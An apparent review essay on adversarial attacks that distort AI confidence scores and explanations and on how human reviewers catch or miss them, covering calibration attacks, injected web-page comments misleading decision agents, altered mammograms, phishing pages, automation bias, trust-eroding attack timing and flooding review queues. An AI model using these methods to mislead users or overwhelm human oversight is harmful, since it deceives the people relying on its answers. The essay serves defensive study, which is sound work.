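Suppose a model assigns 95% confidence to its answers on 10,000 ordinary inputs and gets 9,500 of them right, so it is perfectly calibrated at that score. An attacker then adds 100 altered inputs that the model also scores at 95% but always gets wrong. Accuracy at that score falls only to 94.1%, so the model still looks well calibrated. But a user who views the result for any of the altered inputs sees a wrong answer labeled "95%".

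If the attacker supplies a share π of the inputs with score p, and the model gets all of those wrong, an answer with that score is right with probability p(1 − π). The share can differ greatly between users. If a dishonest clinic has altered half the high-scoring scans that reach one insurance clerk, answers with a score of 95% are right only 47.5% of the time for that clerk.

The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort N answers into bins by confidence and average the gap between confidence and accuracy:

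ECE = sum over bins b of (n_b/N) · |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

*Too Fast to Doubt?* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured how far an attack can raise this error. It tested four "decision models", which choose an action, such as a button to click, and return a probability without writing out any reasoning. Each of 1,440 synthetic web pages contained records and a question. For example, the records might give A as 2 and B as 3, and the question might ask whether A is greater than B. The attacker could change only an outsider's comment. Some comments stated a false conclusion, such as that A is greater than B. Others misinterpreted the records, for example by claiming that A denoted −2 and B denoted −3.

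On unaltered pages, the models had an average accuracy of 91.0% and an expected calibration error (ECE) of 2.6%. The ECE rose to 36.7% with false conclusions and 36.1% with false meanings. For one model, Jev 1.13, false conclusions lowered accuracy from 94.8% to 36.8%, but average confidence fell only from 93.0% to 83.4%. Three-quarters of the answers that changed from right to wrong still had a confidence of at least 80%. Raising the confidence threshold didn't reliably remove the errors, and sometimes it increased the error rate among the remaining answers.

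The models didn't all fail in the same way. When the comments gave false meanings, the average confidence of OpenAI's Luna Decisions fell to 54.8%, which would have given a user some warning. The attacks were also readable sentences, so a person looking at the page could have compared the comment with the records, though Li and colleagues didn't test whether people would do so.

Attacks on pixels can make confidence scores misleading by raising them above the scores for unaltered images. Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, ran PGD on 14 CIFAR-10 models with a budget of 8/255. In about 98% of pairs of one unaltered and one attacked image, the attacked image had the higher confidence. *Calibrating Uncertainty for Zero-Shot Adversarial CLIP* (2025) reports that CLIP also became more certain under attack on most of 16 datasets.

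### Attacks that change only the score

An attacker can also change a model's confidence without changing the label it predicts. Inputs that do this aren't adversarial examples in the strict sense, because they don't make the label wrong, but attackers make them in much the same way.

Galil and El-Yaniv (2021), in *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy*, introduced an attack that works as follows:

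1. It checks whether the model's answer is right.
2. If the answer is right, it alters the image slightly to lower the confidence. If the answer is wrong, it alters the image to raise the confidence.
3. If the change would alter the answer, it tries again with a smaller change.

The attack changes a network's confidence scores but not its accuracy, so a company that monitors only accuracy won't notice it. In one example, a network had high confidence when it correctly recognised a tank and low confidence when it mistook a pair of binoculars for one. After the attack, it was more confident about the binoculars. Under the strongest attack on EfficientNet, an ImageNet classifier, about 20% of the network's most confident answers were wrong.

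The changes can be smaller than in an ordinary attack because they don't have to push the image across a decision boundary. The method also worked against averages of several networks and against SelectiveNet, which learns during training when to abstain. The method's main limitation is that the attacker has to know the right answer for each input. A fraudulent borrower knows whether they intend to repay their own loan, but someone altering thousands of other people's photographs may not know what each one shows.

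In *Calibration Attacks*, Obadinma, Zhu and Guo (2024) tested several attacks of this kind on a traffic-sign classifier, using queries without access to its parameters. The classifier's accuracy stayed at 97.2% throughout.

| Attack | Average confidence | ECE | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.0% | 1.9% | – |
| Raise every score | 99.8% | 2.9% | 1 |
| Lower every score | 59.1% | 39.6% | 103 |
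| Lower the score of right answers, raise that of wrong ones | 59.7% | 41.9% | 102 |

The second row may be the most dangerous for a driver. The classifier misread only 2.8% of the signs, too few to change the ECE much, but its average confidence across all signs was 99.8%, so it must have averaged more than 90% confidence in those errors. Lowering the scores changes the ECE much more, but it mainly leads users to reject right answers or sends reviewers cases that didn't need review.

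These attacks can also be harder to detect. On CIFAR-100, one detector perfectly separated ordinary query attacks from unaltered images, but did little better than chance when the attack only raised confidence. Detectors did much better, though, on traffic signs when the attacker used gradients. *The Confidence Trap* (2026) extends the attacks to networks that classify items by their links to other items. *CalCErt* (2026) takes a first step towards proving how far small perturbations can worsen calibration in medical image classifiers.

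Attackers can also manipulate the confidence that language models state in words, as in "B, 80%". Obadinma and Zhu (2025), in *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks*, replaced words with synonyms, introduced typos or added trigger words to a model's instructions, and kept the changes that lowered its stated confidence. Average confidence fell by up to 30%. The answers often changed as well, although the attack didn't target them. The study used Llama 3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, which are now old, so its figures may not apply to current models. It didn't try to raise confidence or test how readers would respond.

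### What people do with a confidence score

People pay attention to confidence scores. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, asked 72 people to predict from census data whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. Each participant made 40 predictions, spread evenly across five levels of model confidence. They gave their own answer first, then chose whether to use the model's. Some also saw how many times out of 10 the model was right about similar people.

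Participants who saw the model's confidence score relied on the model more when the score was above 80%. Those who didn't see it relied on the model about equally at every confidence level. The display worked as intended, but it didn't make final decisions more accurate. Participants were right 65% of the time on their own, compared with 75% for the model, and the cases that were hard for the model were also hard for them, so they had no better answer when a low score made them cautious.

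*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) did find a benefit. Its 1,626 participants either judged whether beer or book reviews were positive or answered law-school admission test questions. The researchers chose examples on which people and the model were about equally accurate. On beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time, the model 84%, and people who saw the model's answer and confidence 89%.

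In the beer study, the model got eight of the 50 reviews wrong, and seven of those eight were in the half with lower confidence. This suggests why a score can help with ordinary errors, since a user could concentrate on the low scores and miss few mistakes. An attacker who raises the confidence of wrong answers removes this advantage.

Neither study used attacked inputs, so the size of the effect under attack is unknown. A calculation with invented acceptance rates illustrates the risk. Suppose people accept 60% of wrong answers when they see no score, but with a score they accept 30% of low-confidence wrong answers and 80% of high-confidence ones. If seven in eight ordinary errors have low confidence, the display lowers acceptance of wrong answers from 60% to about 36%. If an attacker gives every error high confidence, the same display raises acceptance from 60% to 80%, and the increase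 would be larger if people followed the score more closely.

Asking users which display they prefer won't reveal this problem. Heuer and Breiter (2020), in *More Than Accuracy*, interviewed 15 people with machine-learning training after they had used three displays for an image classifier. The first showed the top label, the second showed the top three labels ranked, and the third added a bar showing each label's probability. All 15 found the bars the most helpful. The study didn't measure whether the bars helped anyone catch an error, and it included no attacks.

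The list of three labels is similar to a conformal prediction set, except that its length is fixed. Nobody chose the plain list as the most helpful display, and five people called it the least helpful. A conformal set might do better, because users could judge the system's uncertainty from its length. But attacks can break the coverage guarantee of ordinary conformal sets, so a short set can be as misleading as a high confidence percentage.

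### Explanations for right and wrong answers

An explanation should help users spot a wrong answer if the reasons look wrong. Bansal and colleagues tested this by highlighting the words that most influenced the model's judgement of a review. For the admission-test questions, they wrote short arguments for the model's answer. Overall, people who saw explanations were no more accurate than those who saw only the confidence score. On beer reviews and test questions, explanations of the model's answer made people more accurate when the model was right and less accurate when it was wrong. Book reviews were an exception, perhaps because most people could easily see the model's mistakes.

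The team also tried a display that showed arguments for the two most likely answers when confidence was low and only for the top one when it was high. People agreed with the model less often in the low-confidence cases, but their final accuracy didn't improve. An attacker who raised the confidence score would also remove the argument for the second answer when users most needed to see it.

Zhang and colleagues tested a chart showing how much each fact about a person contributed to the model's prediction. The chart had no clear effect on reliance or accuracy, but only nine people saw it, so the study could easily have missed a modest benefit.

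For images, the usual explanation is a heatmap of the regions that most influenced the answer. In several examples that Obadinma and colleagues examined, heatmaps made with a common method called Grad-CAM hardly changed after an attack shifted the confidence by at least 10%. A user would have seen the right part of the picture highlighted and had no reason to doubt the score.

An attacker can also target the heatmap itself. The software calculates many heatmaps from the model's gradients, so an attacker with the model can search for a perturbation δ that minimises

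‖H(x + δ) − H_target‖² + c · ‖f(x + δ) − f(x)‖²

H is the heatmap, H_target is the heatmap the attacker wants the user to see, and f is the list of class probabilities. The second term keeps the model's output nearly unchanged, and c sets its weight. To make a wrong answer look justified, the attacker would replace the second term with one that rewards the wrong label.

Written explanations give an attacker more freedom. In *When AI Persuades*, Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026) showed each of 205 people 40 questions, with a language model's answer and explanation for each question. For 10 questions, the answer was right and the explanation valid. For the other 30, the answer was wrong and the model was told to defend it. Participants rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 7 and gave the main reason for their rating.

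People gave the explanation as their reason about 65% of the time. In those cases, average trust was 4.53 for wrong answers and 4.59 for right ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. When people relied on their own knowledge, trust was 4.47 for wrong answers and 5.76 for right ones.

People were probably better at spotting wrong answers than the near-tie suggests. Someone who recognises a wrong answer is likely to give their own knowledge as the reason for their rating, so looking only at explanation-based ratings leaves out many of the errors people caught. Across all responses, trust was about 0.37 points higher for right answers than for wrong ones, which is still a small difference on a seven-point scale.

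How well people distinguished right answers from wrong ones depended heavily on the question's difficulty and subject. On easy questions, their average trust rating was 3.69 for wrong answers and 4.98 for right ones. On hard questions, they trusted wrong answers slightly more than right ones. They also trusted wrong answers more in biology and medicine (5.10 against 4.76), but much less in mathematics and logic (3.95 against 4.98). The most persuasive explanations tended to combine a neutral tone with citations, statistics or equations.

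Fan and colleagues did not test adversarial examples, because their attacker controlled the explanation and left the question unchanged. An altered input could have a similar effect if it made a language model give a wrong answer and then argue for it. The study also measured the trust participants reported, not what they went on to do. Three-quarters of the answers were wrong, which may have made participants more suspicious than people who seldom see their system fail.

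### Displays that respond to the user's trust

The same display can be too persuasive for one user and not persuasive enough for another. Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) studied this in *Adjust for Trust*, with laypeople answering science questions and doctors making diagnoses. Each participant worked through 30 cases. In each case, they gave an initial answer, saw the AI's answer and confidence, and gave a final answer. They then learned the correct answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

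When doctors' trust in the AI was high, they accepted 26% of its wrong diagnoses, compared with 8% when their trust was lower. When their trust was low, they rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses, compared with 40% at other times. Srinivasan and Thomason therefore changed the display according to each doctor's latest trust rating. It showed reasons for the AI's answer when trust was low, and reasons the answer might be wrong when trust was high. This reduced inappropriate reliance (accepting wrong answers or rejecting right ones) by up to 38% and improved accuracy by up to 20%.

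Another intervention made people pause before they could continue. The pauses reduced overreliance but didn't stop people from rejecting correct advice, probably because a pause gives a doubtful user more time but no new reason to accept it.

The studies had no attacker. Most used a simulated AI whose confidence was either calibrated or somewhat too high, although the main findings also held with a real language model. Because the display depended on the user's trust, an attacker who only raised the confidence score couldn't directly turn off the counter-argument. But a user with low trust would see reasons in favour of the answer even if an attacker had caused that answer.

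Trust would also be hard to measure in real products. The participants reported their trust after every case, and Srinivasan and Thomason couldn't reliably infer it from behaviour alone. The participants also learned the right answer each time, whereas a user who accepts a wrong output caused by an attack may never find out, in which case their trust would stay high or even rise.

### Alternatives to a single percentage

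An interface could show evidence that is harder to control than the model's own score. The table compares some options with the usual percentage.

| What the user sees | How an attacker could mislead the user | Tests on people |
|---|---|---|
| A confidence percentage | Raise the score along with the wrong answer | Zhang and colleagues and Bansal and colleagues, on unattacked inputs |
| Whether several models agree | Build an attack that transfers between them | None in Obadinma and colleagues' study |
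| Whether the answer survives small changes | Search for an altered input whose wrong answer is stable | None in Kalita and Singh's study |
| Where each part of the input came from | Get false content into a trusted source | None in Li and colleagues' study |
| Which claims the system could not check | Leave out claims that a checker would flag | Fan and colleagues proposed this but did not test it |

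Agreement between models is useful only if an attack on one doesn't also affect the others. Obadinma and colleagues attacked a vision transformer and measured the effect on the average of its output and that of a second, different network. The pair's average confidence fell from 92.0% to 70.8%, while its ECE rose only from 2.8% to 9.1%. The pair's accuracy must also have fallen, from at least 89% to at most 80%, since ECE can't be smaller than the gap between average confidence and accuracy. The small rise in ECE therefore makes the pair look better protected than it was. Averaging also hides any disagreement between the networks, which might have been a more useful warning than the combined score.

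Kalita and Singh tested stability by applying six mild changes to each image, including a slight rotation, blur and compression. They recorded how often the label stayed the same and how much the confidence moved. On ordinary images, this was worse than plain confidence at identifying errors, and for one group of networks it took 8 to 15 times as much computation. Their mathematics helps explain why. If γ is the gap between the two highest raw scores and Δ is the list of changes to all the raw scores, the label can change only if

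γ ≤ √2 · ‖Δ‖

The confidence score already reflects the gap γ, so stability adds information only if wrong answers move more than right ones with the same gap. On ordinary images, they moved only slightly more.

Under attack, stability was a much better measure of trustworthiness than confidence. With a budget of 2/255, it correctly ranked the unaltered image as more trustworthy in 83% of pairs, compared with 37% for confidence and 50% for guessing. An attacker who knew about the test could evade it by searching for a stable wrong answer, but at 8/255 only 9% of those attacks changed the label. When the search gave less weight to stability, 86% of attacks changed the label, and the test ranked only 67% of pairs correctly. Kalita and Singh didn't try stronger attacks of this kind, so these figures may be too favourable to the test.

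Showing where the input came from could help when an outsider controls only part of it. Li and colleagues told the models to ignore outside information, which cut the attack's success rate against Jev 1.13 from 61.6% to 10.1%. But a model can't ignore the comments when it summarizes a forum discussion. When the researchers instead told the models to weigh outside information carefully, false conclusions succeeded less often, but three of the four models accepted false meanings more often. A label such as "from an outside commenter" might have similarly mixed effects on people.

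A system could state plainly what it hasn't checked instead of reducing everything to one number. Fan and colleagues suggest looking up every figure and citation in an explanation and marking each as verified or unverifiable. This would address the features that made false explanations persuasive, though an accurate citation can still be used to support a wrong conclusion.

An interface could also show whether the model worked through the problem before answering. In a smaller test by Li and colleagues, Luna Decisions answered 38.5% of 96 attacked pages correctly when told to treat outside information carefully. GPT-6 Luna, which has the same base model but wrote a short chain of reasoning first, answered 95.8% correctly. The reasoning raised the average response time from 0.29 to 1.94 seconds. A user deciding whether to let an agent click a payment button might find the warning "answered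 without checking the records" more useful than a confidence score.

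## What human reviewers catch and miss

A reviewer can stop a wrong answer by judging the case independently and disagreeing with the model, or by noticing that someone has tampered with the input. The 25 people who listened to Yakura and colleagues' birdsong clips judged every clip correctly, but none of them noticed the tampering.

Reviewers who can overrule the model can correct its mistake without noticing the tampering if they judge the input afresh. A perturbation too small to see leaves intact everything they would normally look at. In *A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety*, Zhou, Zuley and colleagues (2021) argue that experts may easily catch this kind of attack on a medical image, because the model's diagnosis won't match the picture. They didn't test this, and it works only if the expert forms an independent opinion of the picture.

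In *Differences between human and machine perception in medical diagnosis* (2022), Makino, Jastrzębski and colleagues blurred mammograms by different amounts and compared how ten radiologists and several neural networks read 720 exams. For soft-tissue lesions, such as masses, blurring made the networks worse at telling cancers from harmless findings but had no measurable effect on the radiologists. The networks relied on fine detail that the radiologists ignored, much of it outside the areas the radiologists found suspicious. This is some indirect evidence that an attacker who changed only that detail might mislead a network without affecting a radiologist.

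The result was different for microcalcifications, tiny specks of calcium that can be a sign of cancer. Blurring hid them from radiologists as well as networks, so an attack on fine detail might affect both.

A study of X-rays made entirely by image generators also shows that detecting a fake and diagnosing from it are separate tasks. When nobody had warned the radiologists about fakes, only 41% suspected any, according to Diagnostic Imaging (2026). In one set of chest X-rays, their accuracy at detecting fakes ranged from 62% to 78%, and RSNA's *Deepfake X-Rays Fool Radiologists and AI* (2026) reports no correlation with years of experience. Yet JUCM's *Deepfake X-Rays Could Be Hard To Spot* gives their diagnostic accuracy as about 92% on real and fake images alike. Reading a fake X-ray correctly doesn't protect anyone, because the image doesn't show a real patient. A reviewer's fresh judgment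 helps only if the attacker has left the important evidence intact.

### Altered mammograms

Zhou and colleagues tested an attack that changes this evidence. They trained one image generator to insert cancerous-looking tissue into mammograms without cancer, and another to remove the signs of cancer from mammograms that had them. They attacked a classifier they had trained themselves, which got 363 of 438 test images right. The alterations reversed its answer on 251 of those 363 images (69.1%).

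That average combines two very different results. Removing a cancer worked on 42 of 44 images (95.5%), while inserting one worked on 209 of 319 (65.5%). A hidden cancer is probably the more dangerous error, since a false alarm usually leads to more tests. Even without an attack, the classifier missed 30 of the 74 real cancers.

These edits changed the diagnostic content of the picture, unlike the faint noise in most research on adversarial examples. The patient's condition is the same, but a careful radiologist might read the edited picture just as the model did. Whether the edited picture counts as an adversarial example depends on whether the right answer is the patient's actual condition or what the picture shows.

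The classifier sorted the altered images by their new labels better than it sorted real images by their true ones. It scored 0.94 on the altered images and 0.82 on the real ones, on a standard measure where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect sorting scores 1.

A fresh look at such a picture doesn't help, so the reviewer has to notice the tampering or find evidence elsewhere. Zhou and colleagues asked five specialists in breast imaging to label 436 images, half of them altered, as real, not real or unsure. They then studied 100 pairs of real and altered images, each with a third image showing the difference, before labelling 440 new images.

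| Experience | Altered images spotted before training | Altered images spotted after training | Real images recognised before training | Real images recognised after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 years | 29% | 30% | 94% | 85% |
| 13 years | 51% | 65% | 65% | 49% |
| 12 years | 35% | 51% | 100% | 97% |
| 7 years | 71% | 70% | 94% | 95% |
| Under 1 year | 44% | 27% | 61% | 65% |

The 29% to 71% range before training is misleading without the results for real images. The least experienced radiologist spotted 44% of the altered images but also failed to recognise 39% of the real ones, which is little better than guessing. The radiologist with 12 years' experience spotted fewer altered images but recognised every real one, so that person's judgement that an image was altered would be much more reliable.

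Training clearly helped only one of the five radiologists. After training, the one with 13 years' experience spotted 14 percentage points more of the altered images but recognised 16 points fewer of the real ones, which suggests they had become more willing to call any image fake. Taking longer didn't reliably help either, since the two radiologists who spent the most time had the lowest overall accuracy.

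Results in a clinic could be worse, because the participants knew that an image might not be real. Half the images in the study were altered. If almost none were, even the best reader, who rejected 6% of real images before training, would raise mostly false alarms, for the same reason as the detector that was right once in 112 alarms. But a radiologist in a clinic can usually check the patient's history and earlier scans. The participants didn't make diagnoses, so the study can't show how many patients would have been misdiagnosed.

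### Perturbations that sway people too

Human perception isn't completely immune to these attacks. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) showed 38 people pictures for about 70 milliseconds each and asked them to choose between two labels, such as cat and dog. They had added a layer to each of ten networks to imitate the blur at the edges of human vision, then computed perturbations to fool all ten at once. The perturbation budget was 32/255, four times the usual one, so the changes were visible.

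A visible change might cause errors just by spoiling the picture. As a control, the researchers turned each perturbation upside down before adding it, which kept its size the same but removed nearly all of its effect on networks. People made more errors when the perturbation was the right way up. In another test, both of the labels offered were wrong. For example, people might have to choose between "cat" and "dog" for a picture of an aeroplane altered towards "dog". They picked the attacker's label more often than chance.

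With no time limit, people generally labelled the altered pictures correctly. Elsayed and colleagues suggest that feedback between stages of the visual system, which takes time, may protect people. But the networks they attacked had no such feedback, so the perturbations may not have been suited to fooling people who could look for longer.

Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, removed the time limit and used much smaller changes. In one experiment, 389 people saw two versions of the same picture, each altered towards a different label, and answered questions such as which of two pictures of an omelette looked more like a cat. At a perturbation budget of 2/255, people chose the version the attack predicted 52% of the time. The figure was 85.3% for a neural network that the researchers hadn't used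 to compute the perturbations.

The effect on people is real but tiny, and participants made few errors when labelling single pictures, even with perturbations of 16/255. This suggests that a faint perturbation is unlikely to change a reviewer's answer in a clear case. It might change the answer in a borderline case, but the experiments didn't test such decisions.

Perturbations computed on robust networks affect people much more than those computed on ordinary networks. In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (2023), people saw each picture for 200 milliseconds and chose one of nine animal categories. At an ℓ2 budget of 30, about 90% of their answers no longer matched the original picture. Spread evenly over a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels, that budget would change each colour value by about 20 on a scale of 0 to 255. If most people now see a different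 animal, the right answer may have changed too. Still, a company that combines a robust model with human review can't assume that the two will fail on different inputs, because an attack strong enough to fool the model may also mislead the reviewer.

Reviewers probably can't reliably guess how a model will label an altered picture. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* concluded that people can do this, but *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* found that people agreed with networks at a rate near chance after controlling for the choice of pictures and the labels offered. Some participants had apparently made educated guesses from superficial features such as colour.

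### Phishing pages that get past the filter

A phishing page has to fool a person as well as a filter, and a change that helps it fool one can make it less likely to fool the other. Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024), in *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?*, showed each of 470 people in the United States screenshots of 15 pages that imitated or belonged to well-known brands. All participants saw genuine pages. Half also saw ordinary phishing pages, and the rest saw adversarial ones, which had evaded a machine-learning detector.

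Across 7,050 responses, participants recognised 62% of the adversarial pages but only 51% of the ordinary phishing pages. They wrongly suspected only 14% of the genuine pages, so the 51% isn't the result of pure guessing.

| Type of phishing page | Share that people recognised |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 51% |
| Altered in the lab by adding typos | 85% |
| Altered in the lab by adding images to the footer, showing the password or changing the background | 50–56% |
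| Found on the web after evading a commercial detector | 63% |

Typos can confuse a detector that uses a page's text, but people also check the text. Of the explanations participants gave for calling a page phishing, 38% mentioned the text and only 9% the images. Changes to the footer, password box or background had no clear effect on people, although a new background alters far more of the screen than a typo does.

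The results for the pages found on the web are harder to interpret. Real criminals made these pages with tricks such as blurry logos, which may have aroused suspicion. But the pages also covered fewer brands and came from a different source than the ordinary phishing pages, and their makers may have been more careless in general.

Participants rarely noticed the alteration unless it was a typo. Of 89 explanations for pages with a changed background, only three mentioned the background, while 43 gave some other reason for correctly calling the page phishing. One participant, for example, thought a page had too many competing brands at the top. People mostly judged the page for themselves, which can work even when they don't notice how the attacker got past the filter.

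Participants' odds of answering correctly were about 16% lower for brands whose websites they visited at least sometimes, perhaps because of overconfidence. All the participants knew the study was about phishing, so people busy with something else would probably do worse.

People spot adversarial phishing pages more often than ordinary ones, but not often enough to make up for the loss of the filter. Yuan and colleagues' own detector caught 98% of ordinary phishing pages. If people fall for 49% of the rest, about one page in 100 succeeds. An adversarial page that has evaded the detector fools people 38% of the time, so even if only one in ten evaded it, almost four in 100 would succeed. Typos work less well for the attacker, but a typo-filled page that evades the detector still fools people 15% of the time, compared with a success rate of about 1% for an ordinary page that has to get past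 both the detector and a person.

### When the reviewer sees the model's answer

A reviewer who sees the model's answer before deciding may not judge the case independently. Automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated suggestion and disregard evidence against it, is one cause of overreliance on the model. Expertise reduces this bias but may not remove it.

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for breast imaging, and showed them suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, gives the results.

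| Experience | Rated correctly with a correct suggestion | Rated correctly with a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The most experienced radiologists were wrong more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. Correct suggestions may have raised the middle column's figures above what the radiologists would have achieved alone, so the table probably overstates the harm from wrong suggestions compared with having no AI.

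AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a study in which the typical reader's sensitivity, the share of cancers detected, fell from 71% to 39% when the AI wrongly suggested that there was no cancer. Readers also looked at the cancers less often and for less time, which may help explain why they missed more of them. An attacker who makes a model miss a cancer could therefore also draw the radiologist's attention away from it without visibly changing the image.

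Other experiments found smaller effects. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, false alarms from the AI reduced the share of cases that inexperienced readers rated unremarkable from 63.3% to 23.3%. Very experienced readers gave that rating equally often with and without the AI. Each group contributed only 30 readings, so the study could have missed a modest effect on the very experienced readers.

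In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, wrong AI feedback on X-rays lowered accuracy by 4.8 percentage points overall and 9.6 points among students. This effect was smaller than in Dratsch and colleagues' study. Participants gave their own answers before seeing the AI's, which may have made them less willing to follow a bad suggestion. But the two studies also differed in their tasks and readers, so the comparison can't show that the order caused the smaller effect.

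A general warning may not stop reviewers from accepting a system's errors. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* cites an experiment in which clinicians followed wrong advice on chest X-rays even after learning that the system was unreliable.

None of these experiments used adversarial examples. But when the perturbation is invisible, the reviewer is in the same position as one given an ordinary wrong suggestion. The attacker can also partly choose how convincing that suggestion is. A radiologist would immediately reject a nonsensical diagnosis, so the attacker would do better to aim for a plausible one.

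### Trust over a series of decisions

An error that the reviewer catches can still do harm later if it makes the reviewer reject correct answers. *Strategic Adversarial Attacks in AI-assisted Decision Making to Reduce Human Trust* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2023) studied an attacker who tries to cause this. The 225 participants identified birds from nine categories with the help of a model that was 96% accurate. For each picture, they gave an answer, saw the model's, and then gave a final answer.

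The researchers used PGD to make the model get five of the first 16 pictures wrong. They chose the five at random for some participants, and for others they chose pictures that people were likely to feel sure about. They predicted this from how often 179 people in an earlier test had agreed with each other. They did not attack the last ten pictures, and the model got those right.

Participants who had seen the model fail on easy pictures agreed with it less often on those last ten pictures (p = 0.031). The effect was small, accounting for about 2% of the variation between participants. They also reported less trust in the model, but this difference could more easily be due to chance (p = 0.07). Seeing the failures had no clear effect on how often people switched to the model's answer after first disagreeing with it. Whether the attack produced a random wrong label or the one the model scored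 as least similar to the picture also made no clear difference.

Every group experienced attacks, so the experiment can't show how much the attacks reduced reliance. It suggests that people judge a model by the cases where they feel sure of the answer. An attacker who wants people to abandon a good model should therefore attack easy cases, while one who wants people to accept wrong answers should attack hard cases, where people are less likely to notice the errors.

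Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2025), in *Position*, simulated the second kind of attacker. In their model, a person's reliance on the AI after each task is

new reliance = α · old reliance + (1 − α) · latest performance

where α sets how slowly reliance changes. The person accepts the AI's answer if reliance is above a threshold and otherwise decides alone. An attack therefore succeeds once but also lowers reliance, which can make the next attack useless.

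Their formulas show how much timing can matter. Suppose there are ten tasks and, as in their simulation, the person is wrong 10% of the time and the AI 20%. Suppose also that every attack makes the AI wrong. The last row assumes that the person starts trusting the AI again after the fourth task.

| Tasks attacked | Expected wrong decisions out of ten |
|---|---|
| First only | 1.9 |
| First two | 1.9 |
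| Last only | 2.8 |
| Last two | 2.7 |
| First and last | 3.3 |

Attacking the first two tasks does no more damage than attacking just the first, because the person has already stopped listening to the AI. If there is a gap between the attacks, the AI can regain the person's trust before the second. In the full simulation, two attacks out of ten did the most damage, and adding more didn't increase it.

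The best time to attack changes if the AI is more accurate than the person. If the AI is wrong 4% of the time and the person 30%, attacking only the first task would cause 3.7 wrong decisions, while attacking only the last would cause about 1.4. Most of the harm would then come from people rejecting a good model, which is what Lu and colleagues' attacker wanted.

The simulation involved no people and assumes that a person's reliance falls after every attack. If people never learn of their mistakes, frequent attacks could keep working. Lu and colleagues reported only average reliance over the last ten pictures, so their experiment doesn't show how quickly trust recovers either.

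Little other research exists to settle these questions. Fan and colleagues searched a list of 9,275 papers on adversarial examples from 2021 to 2025 and found only nine that dealt meaningfully with human factors. They first filtered titles and abstracts by keyword, which left 5,719 papers, then used software to compare the abstracts with descriptions of six topics, and finally checked the matches by hand. The software could have missed relevant papers, but even ten times as many would be about 1% of the total.

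### Flooding the queue

An attacker can also defeat review by overloading reviewers. *DDoD* (Tag, van Berkel and colleagues, 2023) describes attacks that aim to exhaust both the computers and the people in a team. An attacker might send inputs that take a model unusually long to process, or that make it unsure, so that it passes them to a person. The paper presents scenarios in several fields rather than an experiment.

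A short calculation shows why a small number of extra cases can matter. If cases arrive at random and vary in length, a simple queue has an average delay, including the review itself, of

delay = 1 / (cases the reviewer can handle per hour − cases arriving per hour)

A reviewer who needs two minutes per case can handle 30 an hour. If 20 arrive each hour, the average delay is 1/10 of an hour, or six minutes. If an attacker adds eight more an hour, the delay rises to 30 minutes. With another two, the queue grows without limit. To keep the delay at six minutes with 28 cases an hour, the reviewer would have to spend about 95 seconds per case instead of 120.

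An attacker who adds inputs to the review queue may only want to delay reviewers. The extra cases could also help another input get past review, since a hurried reviewer may rely more on the model's answer. The attack takes little effort if the added inputs need only confuse the model, because the attacker doesn't have to produce any particular wrong label.

### When review helps

Review is most useful when the reviewer has evidence the attacker couldn't alter. Even a perfect alteration to a mammogram may not fool a radiologist who can compare it with last year's scan or a biopsy result. Someone who doubts a payment request can call the supposed sender on a number they already have. Neither the model's answer nor an explanation generated from the same altered input can provide this check. Asking reviewers to record their own answer before seeing the model's should help keep their judgement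 independent, although the direct evidence for this is weak.

Reviewers also need time to use that evidence, but looking longer isn't enough. In both the phishing and mammogram studies, people who took more time were no more accurate. Extra time probably helps more when reviewers can request another scan or contact the customer than when they can only keep looking at the same picture.

The experiments provide little evidence about how a reviewer's authority affects oversight, because participants were free to disagree with the AI and faced no consequences at work for doing so. A real reviewer may have to justify every disagreement, or may see a payment only after it has gone through. Even where the law requires human oversight, reviewers can prevent harm only if they are able to stop the action.

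Reviewers' workload has to be manageable during an attack as well as on an ordinary day. If a company plans only for the average number of cases, an attacker can submit so many that reviewers have less time to check each one carefully.

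## Cross-checks, fallbacks and controls that limit the harm

A product can check the model's answer against other evidence without involving a person, switch to a safer mode when the two disagree, and limit what a wrong answer can trigger. Raff and colleagues argue that such changes around the model can often manage the risk of attack without the drawbacks of a robust model.

### When a second check helps

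The chance that two checks both fail is

P(both fail) = P(first fails) × P(second fails, given that the first has failed)

Suppose two checks each fail 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, both checks fail 1% of the time. If the second fails in half the cases where the first does, both fail 5% of the time. Testing the checks separately wouldn't reveal the difference, because each would still fail 10% of the time, so the developer has to run both on the same inputs.

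Some of those inputs should be attacks, because if an attacker can always defeat the first check, only the second can stop them. A second model given the same picture may offer limited protection, since an input that fools one model can also fool another. An attacker with copies of both models can also design an input to fool both, as Carlini and Wagner did with a classifier and its detector.

Checks that use different kinds of evidence are harder to defeat at the same time, and Evtimov and colleagues recommend combining several types of input for this reason. Some objects can mislead depth sensors, but they are more conspicuous and harder to make than a printed sticker. A depth sensor can't read the number on a speed-limit sign, though, so it can confirm only that something sign-shaped is there. A second lens of the same kind may add no protection, as with the stereo camera that had one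 marked cover.

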